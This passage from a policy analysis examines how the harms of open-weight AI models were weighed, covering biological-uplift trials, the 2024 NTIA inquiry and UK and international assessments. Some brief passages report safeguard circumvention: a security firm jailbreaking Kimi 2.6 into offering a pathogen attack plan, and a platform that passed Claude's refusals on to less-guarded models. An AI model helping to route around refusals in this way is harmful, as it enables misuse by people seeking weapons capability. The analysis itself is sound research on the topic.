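Critics also objected to funding from Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker that gives heavily to work on catastrophic risks. It paid for the Llama 2 experiment and Sandbrink's doctorate. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist, was the senior researcher on both the classroom paper and the Llama 2 paper, and Emily Soice also worked on both. Politico made a broader charge in late 2023, reporting that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies.

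A commenter in another forum discussion, *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, summarized the accusation in *Propaganda or Science?* as a claim that Open Philanthropy was either overseeing its grants badly or deliberately paying for propaganda. The commenter agreed that the research was poor but was unsure about the rest.

Four papers from one circle of researchers with shared funding are weaker evidence than four independent findings. But the shared funding cannot settle whether the claim is true, and the researchers disclosed their funding. Next, both critics and defenders wanted a test with a proper comparison group.

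### Tests with a comparison group

Two such tests appeared in January 2024. At RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams plan fictional biological attacks, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. Experts judged how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference. OpenAI ran a study with 100 participants, half biologists with doctorates and half students. Those with GPT-4 did slightly better on average than those with only the internet, but the difference was not statistically significant. These were reasonable tests of early models, and both covered only planning and information on paper.

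*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial run in the summer of 2025 with 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the web and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and gave the other 76 access only to the web. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The staff who scored their work did not know who had used a model.

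The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

Other results slightly favoured the models. Participants with models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of those without. They also got further before giving up or running out of time. But the models often produced wrong genetic sequences for another task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, participants with models came to see them as less useful, while those without became more confident that a model would have helped.

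The trial turned out to be too small. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the fact and estimated that a language model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

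Before the trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, a ratio of 2.25. The pooled estimate for the three core tasks ranges from 0.69 to 2.35, which includes that ratio. The trial does make a large effect, such as a fivefold increase, unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models in this setting. It provides little evidence about skilled users or later models. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to obtain materials, so the tasks were easier than they would be outside the trial.

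The two to three years in Amodei's warning ended in July 2026. A month later, in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), RAND's Steph Guerra said AI's biological abilities were advancing very fast but "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". This does not prove Amodei wrong, since he had warned of a substantial risk, but it means governments and developers had spent three years preparing for a capability that, by Guerra's account, had mostly not arrived.

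### Open models and real users in 2026

Gopal and colleagues predicted that open models would become far more capable while their safeguards remained easy to remove, and they were largely right on both counts. Guerra's team at RAND found that the safeguards of open-weight models were cheap to remove and that the models were "quite comparable" to frontier models, the most advanced ones available. But capable models were only part of what Gopal and colleagues predicted, and the RAND results do not show how much such a model would help an actual attacker.

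The public knows less than that about most open models. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 model families released from 2025 to April 2026 for four evaluation practices suited to open weights. One family met all four, and most met none.

Striking demonstrations still get attention even when they lack a comparison group. In September 2026 the security company Mindgard got around the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. CBS News reported that the model then offered, among other things, a plan for an attack with AI-designed pathogens. The offer does not show that the plan would work or that it contains anything a search engine would not find.

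Better evidence about real users came from a closed model. *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* covers misuse of Claude that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas from fraud to biology. Anthropic described five cases that could have supported the development of biological weapons. It also found about 35 research efforts of possible concern in 30 days of activity, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*.

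The people in the five cases were working scientists. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*, Anthropic could not say that they meant harm. It considered the cases evidence of what its models can do, but not evidence that anyone would use the results for a weapon. Much of this work could equally serve vaccine research.

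These cases differ from what the 2023 papers warned about. Soice and colleagues feared amateurs using a chatbot, whereas Anthropic found trained researchers who used Claude for planning, analysis and writing. For such people, the relevant question is how much a model speeds up their work or extends what they can do, and a trial on novices cannot measure that.

One case is indirectly relevant to open weights. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes a platform that gave users access to Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it. When Claude refused a request, the platform passed it to other models with looser safeguards. Those models may not have been open-weight, but an open model with its refusals removed would serve the same purpose. Anthropic's control over access to Claude was also limited, because the operator returned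 under new identities after Anthropic banned its accounts.

### Four explanations for biology's rise

If the published evidence was so thin in 2023, something else must have helped put biology first. Each of four common explanations makes a prediction that can be checked against the record.

| Explanation | What we should find if it was the main cause |
|---|---|
| New evidence | Strong results before biology's rise, and less attention to it after weak ones |
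| Organised advocacy | A few connected groups behind the main documents, with recommendations that go beyond their findings |
| Ease of measurement | Question sets on biology in wide use before the rise, and equal attention to other harms that are easy to test |
| An existing taboo | Quick agreement across political parties, and as much attention to chemical and nuclear weapons |

None of these explanations is fully adequate. Advocacy best explains the timing, but only alongside the fact that GPT-4 had just made the argument plausible. The taboo against biological weapons helps explain why politicians accepted the argument so readily, and measurement helps explain why developers kept it.

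New evidence was not the main reason biology came first in 2023, because the concern preceded the controlled tests. When senators took up biology that July, the public had only a one-hour exercise, the mostly reassuring tests in GPT-4's system card and Amodei's summary of a secret study. The controlled tests later found little, yet in 2026 Hong and colleagues could still cite Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the White House among those who treated biology as one of the most important emerging risks. It is more plausible that new evidence played a smaller part. GPT-4 was much better than its predecessors, and people who tested such models in private were shaken by what they saw. Guerra, who was on a small federal team a few years ago, remembers watching models answer questions about biological attacks creatively, fluently and with great confidence. That was a sensible reason to start investigating,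 though a fluent answer can still be wrong or easy to find elsewhere.

The advocacy explanation fits the authors and funders of the 2023 papers, and it fits the step from a 17-person hackathon to a proposed liability law. Amodei also referred senators to similar concerns that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had raised in testimony that March. The explanation fits later events less well. RAND and OpenAI published results that weakened the argument about biological risk. The funders of the laboratory trial included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, and Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Both had a representative on the trial's advisory board, but the trial reported no significant effect on its main measure. People running a propaganda campaign would probably not fund such a test and publish the result.

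Amodei's testimony suggests a reason, besides advocacy, for choosing biology over loss of control, which worried many of the same people. He thought the long-term risks of uncontrollable AI were too abstract and distant to make policy about directly, and suggested approaching them through more imminent risks "that serve as practice for them". Biological risk was concrete enough for a Senate hearing, and a rule requiring developers to test for it would also create the testing system that Amodei wanted for all the other risks.

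The question sets that measure models' biological abilities came too late to explain why biology ranked first in 2023. LAB-Bench, which tests knowledge and reasoning for biological research, dates from 2024, and the Virology Capabilities Test from 2025. They do help explain why biology stayed first. A developer can run a question set on every new model, compare scores and set a limit, which is much harder to do for harassment. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections to keep the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It did so as a precaution because the model had scored higher than earlier models on its evaluations, and it could do this without knowing how much the model would help anyone in a laboratory.

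In the 2025 trial, high scores were a poor predictor of results in the lab, and the question sets are also becoming less informative. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks no longer provide useful information, although some difficult ones still separate stronger models from weaker ones. Cyber offence is also easy to measure, because testers can see whether a model breaks into a system, so ease of measurement cannot be what set biology apart.

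The taboo against biological weapons may help explain the alarm in both parties at the hearing, but it cannot explain why biology rose when it did. Governments agreed to ban these weapons in a 1972 convention, and senators of both parties already thought they were bad, whereas Republicans and Democrats might disagree about what counts as disinformation. But the taboo was just as strong in 2019, when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 over fake news and spam. Chemical and nuclear weapons are also under heavy international restrictions, yet Amodei named both and still gave biology most of his attention. Severity may be part of the reason, since a pathogen can spread far beyond the place where someone releases it.

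## How did the 2024 US government inquiry weigh each harm?

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which named biological weapons in its definition of a dangerous model and started a government inquiry into open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the results in July 2024. It found the clearest added risk in abuse imagery, which the order's definition leaves out. It also found that no existing model gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons than the internet did, and it recommended no restrictions on open weights.

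### The order's definition

The order defines a dual-use foundation model by its training, size, breadth and abilities. The developer has trained it on broad data, generally without human labels. It has at least tens of billions of parameters and applies to a wide range of contexts. It also performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The definition gives three examples of the danger, in this order:

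1. making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire or use CBRN weapons;
2. enabling powerful cyberattacks on many kinds of target by finding and exploiting software weaknesses automatically;
3. allowing a model to evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The definition introduces its three examples with "such as by", so other dangers could also qualify, and it doesn't rank the three. The choice of examples still emphasises some fears over others. The first example concerns non-experts, the group the MIT team worried about. Disinformation, fraud and abuse imagery are not listed. An image generator might qualify as a risk to public safety, but only if it had tens of billions of parameters.

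A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against the dangerous uses. This is appropriate for open-weight models because users can remove their safeguards.

Section 4.6 of the order required the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NTIA, to consult the public and report to the president on the risks and benefits of dual-use foundation models with widely available weights. The section did not single out any harm. The order's definition of dual-use foundation models included a size limit, so the inquiry did too, and NTIA applied it as a minimum of 10 billion parameters. President Donald Trump revoked the order in 2025.

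### The questions and the comments

NTIA published its questions in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 26 February 2024 as *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA warned that open models could make it easier to create intimate images of people without their consent and to run mass disinformation campaigns, and that people might use them to develop attacks on closed models. The notice did not mention biological weapons. NTIA quoted the order's definition but ended the quotation just before the three dangers.

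NTIA asked the public nine numbered questions, most in several parts, and accepted answers until 27 March. It asked which risks were the most severe and which the most likely. The distinction is useful because someone could reasonably answer "a pandemic" to the first and "abuse imagery" to the second. NTIA also asked whether the government should look at models outside the order's definition, so it had seen early on that the definition might be too narrow.

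NTIA received 332 comments and held two public events. Its report doesn't count how many comments raised each harm, but its endnotes quote many of them, and the priorities differ considerably:

- Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, described a harm "occurring today". People were using open models to turn innocent pictures of children into sexual ones for extortion, and children were using such images to bully each other.
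- The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies epidemics and biological threats, pointed to Evo, an open model trained on genetic data. Less than a month after its release, someone had trained it further on the protein shells of viruses that infect humans. The centre's point was that a developer who leaves a dangerous ability out of an open model cannot be sure it will stay out.
- The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, wanted the government to compare large open models with closed models, the internet and smaller models. It noted that smaller models carry similar risks and that controlling their spread would be much harder, if not impossible.
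- RAND said that publishing weights can help safety research. It also advised anyone planning controls to consider which foreign developers could build an equally capable model.
- Google called the benefits of open models profound but saw a risk that they would accelerate harms such as "deepfake imagery, disinformation, and malicious services".

NTIA chose these passages, so an organisation may have raised other harms as well. Even so, the differences closely follow expertise. The child-protection group Thorn wrote about children and the Johns Hopkins health-security centre wrote about viruses, so the comments are a poor guide to which harm is greatest. Thorn described a harm that had already happened, while the Johns Hopkins centre described a possible one and acknowledged in another passage that nobody had yet published a study of how much tools like Evo would help someone design a biological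 weapon.

Commenters agreed more about method, and most who addressed it wanted NTIA to judge open models by their marginal risk. NTIA did so, borrowing the idea from Kapoor and colleagues' six-step test.

### Biological and other CBRN weapons

In *Public Safety*, its chapter on weapons and cyberattacks, NTIA bases its concern about CBRN weapons on features that all open models share. More people can use them, and modified versions can spread without the developer knowing.

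Despite this, NTIA found that no current model, open or closed, helped with these tasks more than information already on the internet did. It thought future models might, especially if developers trained them on confidential or carefully selected data about such weapons, or if the models became much better at multi-step reasoning.

The finding about current models goes further than the evidence supports. Its endnote cites no test of uplift, only a possible counterexample, AlphaFold, which is Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. Elsewhere in its discussion of CBRN weapons, NTIA relies mainly on RAND's January 2024 experiment, which found no significant difference. That result doesn't establish that no model helps anyone, and NTIA itself warned that earlier evaluations might not cover all the available open models. NTIA could more safely have said that nobody had yet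 demonstrated uplift.

Like the critics, NTIA also doubted that information was the main obstacle to making a weapon, and it wanted any estimate of the added risk from open models to cover the whole process.

The size limit also suited biological design tools poorly, because those with more than 10 billion parameters were only beginning to appear. Evo, for example, had 7 billion. NTIA decided to include sufficiently capable design tools of any size in its discussion because they might help people create weapons.

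### Cyber offence and loss of control

NTIA called the marginal risk of cyber offence unclear. It described several ways to use an open model in an attack, such as writing phishing emails, finding software flaws, producing malware and extracting data from other AI models. It cited one reported case involving an open model. The body of the report says Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers steal employees' login details, but an endnote states this as fact. The strongest research NTIA cited, on AI agents that could break into websites without human guidance, used closed models.

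There were also reasons to think open models would change little. Attackers could already download free tools such as Metasploit, which tests systems for known weaknesses, and might see no point in learning a new method. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expected any near-term help from AI in finding and exploiting flaws to go mostly to attackers who were already capable. Defenders also benefit, because a company can run an open model on sensitive security data without sending it to anyone else.

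In a comment to the inquiry, OpenAI said that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in cyber operations, and that it could not have done this if the groups had been running the models on their own hardware. NTIA accepted that closed access had helped, but pointed out that the groups had used closed models, which suggests that adversaries may do so even when open ones are available.

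Loss of control is the third danger in the order's definition, but it is not one of the two public safety risks that NTIA set out to examine. NTIA discusses it mainly in an endnote to the glossary, calling the risk "as-yet speculative" and saying it would probably require abilities beyond those of any known system and wider permissions than people then gave to AI. NTIA adds that open weights could matter because users can remove safeguards and deploy a model with permissions its developer never intended. It goes no further because it judged AI agents too undeveloped for a meaningful discussion.

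That was a fair description of agents in mid-2024, most of which could not reliably carry out complex tasks, but the president still received no assessment of one of the three dangers named in his order.

### Abuse imagery

NTIA's *Societal Risks and Well-Being* finds that open models increase the risk of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) compared with both closed models and existing technology. NTIA reaches no such unqualified conclusion about any other harm in the six categories.

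The comparison with older technology, like Kapoor and colleagues', is based on how much less skill a user needs. Before generative AI, most synthetic CSAM was unrealistic, for example in the style of anime. With an open model, a person needs only a set of pictures for further training, or a "nudifying" app that someone else has built on such a model. The results can look like real photographs, and many of the adults shown have never shared a nude picture of themselves online.

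Closed models differ because their providers can block requests, though the blocks can fail. The sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed generator. The web version of the chapter adds that open models nevertheless produce most such material, but NTIA cites no source for this.

NTIA's main example is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator with 860 million parameters. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in its training data. The model can produce CSAM directly, and people have built apps on modified versions. NTIA was especially concerned that large numbers of generated images can overwhelm online platforms' staff and the police who have to process reports.

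NTIA did not estimate how much AI-generated CSAM open models had added, and it said precise estimates were hard to produce for any of the social harms. But it cited researchers who had documented large increases in this material since open models appeared, whereas for CBRN weapons it was reasoning about models that did not yet exist.

### Political deepfakes and disinformation

NTIA comes close to contradicting itself on political deepfakes (fabricated recordings or videos of real people). It begins by saying that open models have introduced marginal risk to democratic processes, but ends by saying that current ones may not make the problem substantially worse, because people can already make deepfakes with closed models.

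Its examples fit the second view better. In January 2024 a fake recording of President Biden's voice discouraged people from voting in the New Hampshire primary, but its makers had used a closed voice-cloning model. Campaigners in India used open models to make videos that addressed voters by name, which caused alarm before the election. Some later accounts suggested that the technology had mostly helped politicians reach people in the country's 22 official languages.

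NTIA described opinion on disinformation as mixed. Some researchers expected language models to make propaganda cheaper, more plentiful and better adapted to its audience. Others replied that writing false stories had never been the difficult part, and that a campaign's success depends on whether people see them. If they are right, a model that makes text almost free adds little unless the quantity overwhelms platform moderators. So there was no longer a clear case for the harm OpenAI had cited first when it withheld GPT-2, even though models had become far better at writing.

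### The case for restriction

The agency's policy arguments do not match its findings. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* names two specific dangers in its case for restricting weights, biological weapons and rival states. Restricting models trained on biological data might make such weapons harder to design and produce. Restricting advanced models might keep "countries of concern" from using American work to gain an advantage in AI research. An earlier chapter explains that such a country could adapt an open American model for military or intelligence work, partly avoiding the effect of US limits on chip exports.

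NTIA mentions abuse imagery only in its arguments against restriction, to show that a badly designed rule could miss important risks, since the models that produce CSAM and NCII have well under 10 billion parameters. It therefore treats the best-documented harm as a reason to doubt restrictions, and biological risk, for which it found no current uplift, as a leading reason to consider them. The endnote supporting the biological argument cites the Johns Hopkins centre's statement that nobody had yet measured the effect.

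The limit on size explains part of this. Under NTIA's test, a risk is marginal only if dual-use foundation models pose it differently from other AI models, including those with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Taken literally, the test excludes abuse imagery, because no open image generator had 10 billion parameters in mid-2024. NTIA still compared open image generators with closed ones and with older technology, and acknowledged that it was extrapolating from models outside its scope. That was sensible, but it means the report's firmest finding is about smaller models than the ones the president had asked about.

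A restriction on future large models would also not affect Stable Diffusion 1.5, which people had already downloaded, so there is good reason to doubt that it would do much to reduce abuse imagery. But this does not explain why small size should exclude image generators from the case for restriction and not biological design tools, some of which have only hundreds of millions of parameters.

NTIA recognized that the number of parameters was a poor guide to capability, noting that Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. It suggested that future definitions also consider the harms a model is known to cause and whether it handles text, images or genetic data. Such a definition could cover image generators, but NTIA did not propose a rule for them. It suggested better moderation on online platforms to address abusive content.

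### Why NTIA chose monitoring

NTIA concluded that the evidence was not strong enough to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. Most research had tested models that were already public, so it was of little help in predicting what a future release would add. A ban would also have made evidence harder to collect, because outside researchers learn about these models by working with the weights.

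Restrictions might also lead companies and researchers to move to countries with looser rules, and developers elsewhere could go on publishing weights whatever the United States did. Several commenters, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that the First Amendment might protect publishing weights as speech, though at least one legal scholar disagreed.

NTIA therefore recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance for each risk, and restrict weights only if the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits. The government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks, so much of the recommendation was about hiring experts and paying for research.

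The plan depends on what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, the government can use that time to act. Commenters disagreed about how long the runway was. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated about a year and a half, while the company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Meta thought no general estimate was possible.

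This plan is reasonable for biology and cyber offence, because developers test their closed models for both. It works less well for abuse imagery. Providers of closed image generators try to block such pictures, so the harm became widespread through open models, and a government watching closed ones would have had little warning. NTIA acknowledged more generally that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after the weights were public.

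The report works through only one example, a weapon. An appendix sorts cases by who could make the weapon with a model's help, from an average person to someone with a specialist doctorate, and by where that person could get the materials, from a local shop to a heavily regulated supplier. This gives a grid of 16 cells, and restricting weights is among the options in 11 of them. For example, if someone with a master's degree could make the weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials.

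For abuse imagery, the answers to the same two questions would already be the most worrying ones, since an average person can make it from photographs found online. NTIA included no grid for that harm. The omission may not mean much, because NTIA had called for a portfolio covering many kinds of risk and presented the appendix only as an illustration. But an official looking for an example to copy would have found only the one about weapons.

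### The inquiry on the four-level scale

No harm gets above level 2 (assessed). NTIA wanted the government to be able to restrict weights in future, but it set no thresholds for doing so, so the report contains no rule under which a harm could stop a release.

Loss of control gets only a 1 for the report because NTIA declined to examine it in depth. Fraud or harassment also gets a 1, because NTIA treated phishing as part of cyber offence and mentioned harassment mainly as a consequence of abuse imagery. The Federal Register notice gets a 1 for cyber offence because of its remark about attacks on closed models. A dash means the harm was not named.

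| Harm category | Order's definition (2023) | Request for comment (2024) | NTIA report (2024) | NTIA's finding on marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 1 | – | 2 | No uplift from current models; future ones may add risk |
| Cyber offence | 1 | 1 | 2 | Unclear |
| Loss of control | 1 | – | 1 | None; too speculative to assess |
| Disinformation | – | 1 | 2 | Mixed, including for political deepfakes |
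| Abuse imagery | – | 1 | 2 | An increase over closed models and existing technology |
| Fraud or harassment | – | – | 1 | No separate finding |

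## How have the UK and international bodies ranked the harms?

UK and international bodies have mostly not ranked the harms of open-weight release. Nine months before the NTIA reported, the British government treated open release as something that could worsen many dangers rather than cause any particular one, and several later assessments did much the same. The bodies that did rank harms were usually ranking the risks of AI in general, and their order often changed when they turned to open weights.

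### Open release as a risk factor

The UK government published the discussion paper *Frontier AI* in October 2023 to prepare for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It groups the dangers into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Before discussing these, it lists open release among the "cross-cutting risk factors" that could worsen several risks at once, along with missing safety standards and competition between developers.

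The passage on open release is even-handed. Publishing a model can't be undone, and removing its safety features is inexpensive, but openness is also essential for innovation and safety research. An API doesn't remove every risk either. Developers had used answers from GPT-3.5, a closed model, to train Alpaca, an open model without the same safety features. An API may also take less skill to use than a downloaded model, which could make misuse easier.

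The paper ties open release to one specific harm, biological risk, noting that biological design tools are often open source, which makes safeguards hard to apply. These specialised tools fall outside the paper's stated scope, which covers only highly capable general-purpose models and excludes AlphaFold by name. The paper discusses them because a general model might operate them for people who lack the expertise.

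The government was cautious about biological risk. It said that experts disagreed about the size of the risk, that current systems still had a limited effect, and that nobody knew whether a model added anything beyond a web search, because no study had controlled for that. The evidence on other harms was more concrete. Criminals were already using AI to run scams and steal login details, and there was some evidence that generated content was helping disinformation campaigns. The government called loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

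The order of the headings is not a ranking of the harms. The first sentence of the section on misuse lists cyberattacks first, disinformation second and biological or chemical weapons last, but the subsections start with biology and chemistry. The government also said that it had picked only a few risks and did not mean to play down the rest.

The UK government ranked harms in a companion assessment of generative AI, whose findings appear in Job Market Monitor's *AI capabilities and risks in UK a discussion paper* (2023). It judged that digital risks (cyberattacks, fraud, scams, impersonation and images of child sexual abuse) were the most likely to occur and would have the highest impact up to 2025. It expected risks to political systems to grow as more people adopted the technology. A horizon of about two years favours harms that have already begun, so the ranking doesn't show which harms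 the government feared most over a decade.

The two documents came out in the same month, but abuse imagery is among the leading harms in one and missing from the main discussion in the other, probably because their scopes differ. The discussion paper excludes both the image generator DALL·E 3 and AlphaFold, but later brings only biological tools back into scope. NTIA's size limit later created the same problem.

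### The Bletchley summit

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. They were "especially concerned" about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI amplifying disinformation. They also named problems of control. The declaration does not mention open weights, so it is not evidence that governments agreed on which harm justifies withholding them.

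The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) place the discussion of open source in a roundtable on unpredictable leaps in capability, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Participants noted that people would connect models to other systems in so many ways that the outcomes were hard to anticipate before release. A separate roundtable covered misuse in biosecurity and cybersecurity.

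The unpredictability of new models is a reason for caution separate from biological risk. If nobody can tell in advance what a model will be able to do, and nobody can recall its weights, a developer has reason to be cautious without naming any harm. But this argument applies to every sufficiently new model, so it doesn't help decide which ones to hold back. Another government paper, the UK's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), predicted that open-source models would keep improving but remain behind the frontier. If so, at least some surprises would show up in closed models first.

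### Near-term harms against catastrophe

In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety" and should pay more attention to near-term risks and commercial opportunities. The committee drew on 41 expert witnesses and more than 900 pages of written evidence.

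The committee thought the near-term security risks came from making existing crimes easier and cheaper. It wanted faster action on cyber security, terrorism, child sexual abuse material and disinformation. It considered a catastrophe, defined as more than 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions in financial damage, unlikely within three years but did not rule one out. It counted the release of a biological or chemical agent among these possible catastrophes. It thought wider fears of human extinction were exaggerated.

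That is the clearest ranking in any of these documents, and it puts biological risk behind abuse imagery and disinformation in urgency. A harm thought improbable in the next three years can still be worth testing for now. The committee called for compulsory safety tests of high-risk, high-impact models, and complained that there were no agreed warning signs for a catastrophe.

The committee did not apply its ranking of harms to open models. In its summary, it warned of "the uncontrollable proliferation of dangerous capabilities" without saying which capabilities. If it had applied the ranking, images of child abuse would have been a leading reason to act on open weights immediately. It instead recommended a quick review of the security implications, and rules that would not stifle low-risk providers of open models.

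The minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, told the committee that if open models could be frozen in their current state, the government "would be very much in favour of it". He worried about what malicious actors could do with the next generation. On this view, the case for restriction rests almost entirely on future models. Biological risk fits that case better than abuse imagery, which people were already making with models anyone could download.

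The parliamentary committee observed that commercial interests partly shaped the arguments it heard. Microsoft and Google, which both had a stake in leading closed models, said that powerful open language models needed more guardrails because of their significant security risks. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned against letting large companies form a protected cartel on the basis of "speculative claims of AI risk". The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, feared that dominant firms would distract policymakers with remote dangers. The evidence for a harm deserves closer scrutiny when the companies citing it would gain from the remedy, although their interest doesn't settle whether the harm is real.

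### Biology in the international reports

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley summit. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, over 30 countries and international organisations nominated the experts who guided the second full edition. No edition ranks the harms, and such a group would struggle to agree on a ranking, but the order in which each edition presents them is still worth comparing.

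| Edition | Order of malicious uses in general | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | Fake content that harms individuals; disinformation; cyber offence; dual-use science | No section of its own |
| First full, January 2025 | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | A section that lists harmful science first, then cyberattacks, sexual deepfakes and political fakes |
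| Second full, February 2026 | Criminal content; manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks | A summary passage on misuse in general, plus figures on open biological tools |

Biology and chemistry come last in the general order each time. This probably reflects the evidence, since the order runs roughly from harms with many known victims to harms that mostly haven't happened yet. The interim edition found no clear current threat from general-purpose AI in biology, but did not rule out a future one.

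In January 2025 the open-weight section reversed that order. Its examples of malicious use begin with science, and the first is the discovery of new chemical, not biological, weapons. Sexual deepfakes, which had far more victims, come after cyberattacks. The list is not a ranking and does not estimate how much open weights add to each harm, so it supports only limited conclusions. But it is a small but clear example of the same experts ordering harms differently when the subject is release.

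The evidence on biological risk had also grown since the interim edition. OpenAI had raised its biological risk rating for its best model from low to medium. That model was closed, so the rating is relevant to open weights only if an open model is expected to reach the same level later.

In the 2026 edition, the summary passage on open weights names no particular harm. Its concerns are that a release is permanent, that safeguards are easy to remove and that use is not monitored. The most specific figures are about biology. Bengio and colleagues report that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. They also report that only 3% of 375 tools in a wider survey have any safeguards.

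Those percentages come from an assessment of only 57 tools, so 23% is 13 tools, eight of which were fully open. The ratings of potential are judgements about what a tool could do, not records of misuse. Because these are specialised design tools, the figures are more direct evidence for controls on that software than for limits on the weights of a chatbot.

People who cite the International AI Safety Report tend to mention fewer harms than it covers. The Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute, a British risk consultancy, titled its commentary on the biological findings "The Open-Source Dilemma" and expected them to dominate policy discussion in the near term. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion piece, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel cite the report as warning that future open-weight releases will probably help even moderately skilled people with cyberattacks or biological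 experiments. Their proposals for preparing society address the same two risks, through stronger security for energy grids and other infrastructure and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These summaries leave out abuse imagery and fraud, which the full report documents. A minister who reads only such summaries will think the experts' argument rests more on biological risk than it does.

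### What the UK's technical agencies measured

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The report gave separate results for biology and chemistry, cyber offence and loss of control, without a common scale. In one study, novices with access to language models were almost five times as likely as novices with only the internet to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. In cyber security, models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from just over a tenth in early 2024.

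The first result has the right comparison group and appears to show the uplift that the 2023 papers lacked, but only in written plans. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, people with models were no more likely to complete the core tasks than people without them.

The Institute's main contribution on open weights was its estimate that open models trail closed ones by about four to eight months. In 2026 it measured the lag again for cyber tasks. A short lag strengthens the case against open release on both biological and cyber-offence grounds, but it doesn't help rank the two. It also has no bearing on harms such as fraud and abuse imagery, for which older open models are already good enough.

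*Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, reports a judgement by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security. The NCSC judged that the spread of open-source and commercially available models will lower the barrier to cyber intrusion for a widening range of attackers. This judgement doesn't mention biological risk, but that is not evidence about the risk, because the NCSC's remit is cyber security. The judgement also covers commercial models, which may be closed.

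RUSI concedes that most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models. One example is a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment and romance fraud until OpenAI disrupted it. This pattern weakens the case against open weights less than it seems to, because developers can document only the misuse they can see. The known cases therefore understate the share that involves open models, though no one can estimate by how much.

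### Methods and actors instead of harms

In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a primer on AI openness that uses marginal risk to weigh the dangers of open-weight models against their benefits. The OECD provided this method for comparing harms but left the comparison to governments.

Research from UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, starts with who might get the technology. Lopez Conte (2026), in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, examines the spread of open-source AI among malicious non-state actors and argues that policy has not kept pace. A related UNIDIR project, *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence*, has two case studies, one on people converting commercial drones and other unmanned vehicles into autonomous weapons and one on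 malicious uses of open-source language models. It then covers export controls and agreements between states as possible remedies.

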